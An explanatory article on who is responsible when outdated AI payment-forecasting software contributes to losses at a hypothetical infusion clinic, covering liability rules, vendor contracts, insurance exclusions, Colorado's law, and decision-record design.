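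Breast screening provides evidence that this kind of selective referral can work. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 80,000 women, software sent most scans to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two, instead of having two radiologists read every scan. In the first results, from 2023, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. But Feng and colleagues also tried using software only for the cases each doctor was likely to get wrong, and this worked no better than replacing doctors entirely.

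Selective referral misses errors that the software makes with high confidence, as it could with a new drug that barely appears in its training data. The clinic should also have someone check a random sample of these high-confidence cases. The checker should decide each case without seeing the software's answer or the biller's, so that neither influences her.

A random audit can also estimate d and f. In a sample of 400 claims, software with a 10% error rate would get about 40 wrong. If the biller had corrected 24 of those, the estimate of d would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The manager could narrow the margin to about 10 points by adding 100 claims with known errors to the biller's queue and removing them before submission. The sample must include claims where the biller agreed with the software, because an audit of overrides alone would leave out the errors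 she missed.

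## Who answers when one wrong prediction passes through several hands?

In a plausible hypothetical, an insurer announces on September 1 that, from October 1, it will pay for one of the infusion clinic's drugs only if the patient has already tried a cheaper one. The vendor trained its current model on claims settled by June, so the model still forecasts a 95% chance that the insurer will pay $9,000 for each infusion. The software works as designed, and every claim matches the clinical note, so nobody violates the False Claims Act.

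### From the order to the loan

The insurer doesn't require prior authorization for this drug, so it applies the rule only when a claim arrives. Between October 1 and November 9, the clinic gives one infusion each to 20 of the insurer's patients and pays its supplier $7,500 per dose. The physician sees the 95% when she orders the drug and assumes coverage won't be a problem. The biller sees the same figure, checks each claim against the note and submits it. The lender adds the 20 claims to the borrowing base and advances about $145,000 against them.

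The first denials arrive on November 10. Twelve of the 20 patients had tried the cheaper drug, and the insurer pays for them two months late, after the clinic sends their records. The clinic spent $60,000 on doses for the other eight, who had not tried it, and will collect nothing for them. Those eight may have to change drugs in the middle of treatment. The 20 claims bring in $108,000, about $37,000 less than the lender advanced, and the clinic owes the difference.

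Both the clinic and the vendor could have noticed the problem earlier. The insurer had emailed the new rule to the clinic's billing mailbox, which receives about 60 such notices a month, but the manager had never assigned anyone to read them. By October 25, the vendor had received denials for the same drug from other clinics but sent no alert. The infusion clinic gave three of the eight uncovered doses after that date.

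| | Could have known before November 10 | Could have changed | Stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Which patients had tried the cheaper drug, but not that it now mattered | The note, and the drug if both suited the patient | Time spent on appeals. A malpractice claim is unlikely if the treatment was sound |
| Biller | The new rule, if she had time to read the notices | The records sent with 12 of the claims. She could also have warned the physician | Her manager's trust, or her job |
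| Manager | That nobody read the notices, and how old the model's data was | Who reads the notices and who compares forecasts with denials | The clinic's $60,000 |
| Vendor | The denials at other clinics | The forecast, or a warning to all its customers | A customer, and any damages the contract allows |
| Credit officer | That one drug accounted for much of the new borrowing | The reserve or advance rate for that drug | Her employer's money if the clinic fails, and her reputation |

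### Holding the last decider responsible

The simplest approach is to hold whoever made the last decision responsible. Nobody then has to reconstruct how the software influenced anyone, and a person who knows she is the last to check has a reason to check carefully.

In the clinic's case, this rule holds the physician responsible for the treatment, the biller for the claims and the credit officer for the loan. The biller was the last person at the clinic to act before the insurer refused to pay. But each claim reached her after the patient had received the drug, so she could have prevented only later doses. The rule is fairer for the 12 late payments, because she could have sent the patients' records with the claims.

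The last person to act often has the fewest options left, which is the best reason not to rely on this rule alone. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), an opinion article, describes the same problem with AI-drafted notes. The vendor disclaims responsibility, the health system installs the tool, and the clinician reviews and signs the note. If the note is wrong, the vendor and the health system can both point to the clinician's signature.

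### Dividing responsibility by knowledge and control

Under a second rule, each party's responsibility depends on what it could have known and done. Bao and colleagues endorse this principle for clinical AI, and the American Medical Association's liability policy is based on it. But the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* says physicians are ultimately responsible for selecting and using AI tools appropriately, and warns that pleading ignorance of a system will probably weaken a physician's defense.

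One can apply the rule by starting with the losses each party could have prevented. If someone at the clinic had read the insurer's notice in September, the clinic could have avoided all eight uncovered doses, worth $60,000. An alert from the vendor on October 25 could have prevented three of them, worth $22,500. The physician and the credit officer could have done little without one of those warnings. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the manager, and a substantial part on the vendor. The biller's share is small because reading the notices wasn't her job.

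The two amounts add up to $82,500, more than the clinic lost, because the clinic and the vendor could each have prevented the same three doses. Someone still has to decide how to split the loss from those doses. Under Colorado's new law, courts must divide fault by relative responsibility when automated decisions lead to illegal discrimination. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the law does not create joint and several liability, which would let a victim collect the full amount from either party. If a court assigned 60% of a $100,000 award to a bankrupt vendor, the victim might therefore collect only $40,000.

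Finding out who knew what can be expensive, and the party with the best evidence may have the most to lose by sharing it. Developers often hold the logs and performance data that a hospital would need to explain a model's failure, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*. The infusion clinic wouldn't know about the October denials unless the vendor told it.

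The rule could also reward ignorance, because a manager who never asks how old the model's data is can truthfully say later that she didn't know. It would be fairer to judge her by what a careful person in her job would have found out.

### Holding the organization responsible

Under a third rule, the organization answers to outsiders even if no employee was at fault. A patient or lender then doesn't have to work out which employee made the mistake. The organization is also more likely than an employee to have money or insurance, and it can change the procedures that led to the error.

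An opinion article in American Banker says courts are placing liability on organizations that deploy AI, though it names no cases. Organizations can be sued over a model they bought from someone else. Patients sued Humana as well as UnitedHealth over nH Predict, although a UnitedHealth subsidiary made the program. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (2025) lists the Humana case as ongoing, so that case doesn't yet establish who will have to pay.

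Under this rule, the infusion clinic's employees pay nothing. The clinic absorbs the $60,000 and repays the lender, even if all its employees did their jobs well. If the clinic fails, the lender absorbs whatever it can't recover.

But the rule doesn't determine which organization should pay when several contributed to the error. If the clinic pays for the whole loss, the vendor has little financial reason to send an alert next time. Employees may also be less careful if the clinic pays for every mistake, although they can still lose their jobs.

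A clinic can combine the second and third rules by answering to its patients and lender as an organization, then looking at who had knowledge and control to decide what to change internally and what to claim from the vendor. The last-decision rule is most useful for telling a patient whom to call first.

### What the vendor has promised

Whether the vendor pays its share depends mostly on its contract with the clinic. Medical Economics (2026) reports that many medical practices sign AI contracts without knowing what happens if a recommendation contributes to a clinical error. Lawyers quoted in *AI vendor contracts shift risk to businesses, lawyers warn* (Minnesota Lawyer, 2025) say AI vendor contracts tend to shift risk to the customer.

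Contracts usually deal with this risk in three ways. One is a warranty, which is a promise about the product. Vendors commonly promise that their software will work as documented, but not that any particular forecast will be right. The clinic's software worked as documented, so the vendor probably didn't break that promise.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually when an outsider sues. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) recommends strong indemnities in health care because AI output can lead to clinical errors and missed diagnoses. Vendors may resist broad ones, especially if they use customers' data to improve models for other clients, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. Even a generous indemnity might not help the infusion clinic, because its loss comes from the insurer's refusal to pay rather than from a lawsuit.

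Even if the clinic has a valid claim, a liability cap limits what the vendor owes. American Banker says vendors cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If the clinic pays $2,000 a month, it could recover at most $24,000 of its $60,000 loss. A contract can set the cap at a multiple of the fees, according to National Law Review, and doubling the cap would raise the limit to $48,000. But many contracts also exclude lost revenue, so the clinic might recover less than the cap.

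The vendor has a legitimate reason to want a cap, because one outdated model can cause the same loss for every customer. If 300 clinics each lost $60,000, the total would be $18 million, but the vendor would collect $7.2 million a year in fees at the infusion clinic's rate. A vendor that promised to cover all those losses would have to charge much more or risk bankruptcy.

The clinic may therefore do better to negotiate for warnings. National Law Review suggests that when a vendor refuses to indemnify a customer for inaccurate output, the customer can ask for help detecting inaccuracies instead. For example, the vendor could promise to disclose the date of its newest training data and to alert customers within two days when denials for any drug rise well above the forecast. The vendor can control whether it does these things, but not what an insurer decides.

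The lender has less protection. The clinic bought the forecasts and passed them on, so the lender may have no contract with the vendor. A lender that wants to rely on the forecasts should negotiate its own right to alerts.

### Product liability and insurance

Product liability law probably wouldn't get the clinic around the contract, because the clinic's unpaid claims are a purely financial loss, and American courts generally leave such losses to contract law. American product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of negligence, but it mainly covers physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself. The American Medical Association compares defective AI to a defective medical device. A patient injured by defective diagnostic software would have a better case than the clinic, though she might have to persuade a court that software is a product.

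The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, removes that obstacle by expressly including software. It compensates individuals for injury and certain damage to property or data, so a European clinic couldn't use it to recover unpaid bills either.

Insurance may not fill the gap. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced an optional generative AI exclusion for general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says commercial insurers have moved from discussing such exclusions to adopting them.

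It is unclear whether the exclusion applies to a payment forecast. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". The clinic could argue that a percentage isn't content, and its insurer could reply that it is a response. That argument wouldn't affect the $60,000, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a business's unpaid bills. It could matter if software contributed to an injury.

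Medical liability insurers are still working out their approach to AI, according to Kumar and Cornacchio (2026) in *AI in Healthcare*. A clinic should ask its insurer in writing which of the clinic's software the policy covers, and ask the vendor for proof of insurance against errors in the vendor's products.

### Colorado's limits on vendor contracts

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 also limits these contracts, which generally can't protect a developer or customer from liability for its own illegal discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the governor signed the bill on May 14 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

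The text the state Senate amended on May 6 also requires developers to tell customers the kinds of training data they used, the limitations they know of, and when they make significant updates (Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026)). The infusion clinic's problem was that the vendor hadn't updated the model, so a notice of updates wouldn't have helped. A statement of known limitations might have, if the vendor had disclosed in it that the newest claims were from June.

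The law would have limited effect on the clinic in any case. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, it exempts most health care providers and insurers subject to the federal privacy law HIPAA, except when they act as employers. It also concerns decisions about individuals, so it wouldn't normally cover a loan to an incorporated clinic. A company that lends to patients is more likely to have to comply.

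### What each decision record should contain

The clinic needs good records to apply the knowledge-and-control rule. Kumar and Cornacchio warn that it may become much harder to reconstruct AI's role after something goes wrong. A useful record has seven parts, shown here as the biller might complete them for one of the eight uncovered doses.

| Part | Entry | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
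| Model version | 4.2, trained on claims settled by June 30 | The model was older than the insurer's new rule |
| Inputs | Diagnosis, drug, dose, insurer, patient's age and sex | The model didn't consider earlier treatments |
| Output | 95% chance of a $9,000 payment | The software gave the biller no warning |
| Evidence seen | The clinical note | She hadn't seen the insurer's notice |
| Decision | Submitted unchanged on October 14 | The patient had already received the drug |
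| Reason for any override | None, because she followed the forecast | She relied on the forecast |
| Name | The biller | Whom to ask about the decision |

Software can fill in most of this automatically. It can also log that the biller opened the note, but not whether she read it. She should have to type a reason only when she overrides the forecast, such as "Insurer changed its rule on October 1."

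The physician and the credit officer need separate records because they saw different information. The officer saw a total, so her record should include that total and the model versions used to produce it. If the vendor later finds that version 4.2 is out of date, the lender can identify every claim it valued with that version.

The clinic should secure access to the vendor's logs in the contract, before any dispute. It should also decide how long to keep its own records. The Colorado bill requires at least three years, but Medicare can require a clinic to return overpayments it identifies up to six years after receiving them, so a clinic that deletes its records after three years could struggle to explain a five-year-old claim.

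Good records also help show whether a review was genuine. The Colorado text defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and doesn't default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The infusion clinic's biller read the notes and could have held the claims, but nobody had told her that the model's data ended in June, so her review probably wouldn't meet this definition.

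### Tracing an error with Decision2Care

Decision2Care, the experimental emergency-care system that Bao and colleagues described in November 2026, shows how detailed a record can be. At each step, the system gives a model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether to order a particular test. It records the question, the patient information it had, the probability of each answer, the rule applied, the action taken and the result. Reviewers can then remove one test result and run the case again to see whether the diagnosis changes.

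The researchers tested the system on the records of 546 past emergency admissions. It was confident in 269 diagnoses, four of which were wrong. In all four cases, the log showed its confidence jumping from 23–47% to 72–85% after a single imaging report. In one, an ultrasound report said the findings were "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, but the diagnosis on record was pancreatitis. When the researchers reran the four cases without the imaging reports, the system got three right.

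This was a retrospective test, so it can't show how clinicians would use the record, how long they would spend reviewing it or whether patients would benefit. The researchers also knew beforehand which diagnoses were wrong, while a clinician reviewing a new case wouldn't and might not think to question a convincing imaging report.

The method would also have trouble finding the infusion clinic's error, because the insurer's new rule was never among the model's inputs. Removing an input can show that the model relied on it too much, but here the forecast could stay near 95% whichever input the reviewer removed.

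*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that deals with missing information more directly. It checks whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. For each case, it gives a decision, the logical steps behind it, the assumptions it made and the conditions that would reverse the decision. A payment forecast comes from statistical patterns, so it has no comparable chain of logic. But the vendor could display the forecast's main assumption next to the number, such as "Assumes the insurer's rules have not changed since June," which the biller could check in a few minutes.

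### Who decides and who pays

The table compares the main decisions in healthcare financing. It describes American law unless it says otherwise.

| Decision | Final authority | Does the law require a person? | Reasons or truthful statement required | Who bears the loss from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Physician, with the patient's consent | Generally yes, because prescribing requires a license | A truthful medical record | The patient. The physician or clinic pays if there was malpractice |
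| Insurer's refusal on medical grounds | Insurer's clinician | Yes in Medicare Advantage and under some state laws | Generally, written reasons | The patient, or the provider if it has already given the care |
| Coding and submitting a claim | Biller or manager, for the clinic | No | A truthful claim | The payer, until it recovers the money from the clinic. The clinic pays more if it knew |
| Severe collection by a nonprofit hospital | The office or committee named in its policy | No, but a software score alone can't rule out assistance | Notice of available help, and written reasons for a decision on a complete application | The patient, if she qualified for free care |
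| Loan to a clinic | Credit officer | No | Reasons for a refusal, though a larger business must request them | The clinic, then the lender if the clinic can't repay |
| Purchase of a clinic's claims | The funder, sometimes through software | No | Often none, if the purchase isn't credit | The clinic or the funder, depending on the contract |
| Loan to a patient | The lender, through an officer or software | No. In the EU and Britain, she can usually ask for a person to review a refusal | The specific main reasons for a refusal | The lender if she defaults. A wrongly refused patient may go without care |

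American law requires a person to make some of these decisions, but it requires truthful statements or reasons for more of them. Requiring a person to decide wouldn't have prevented the infusion clinic's loss, because people ordered every dose and submitted every claim. They needed someone to read the insurer's notice and tell them what was in it.
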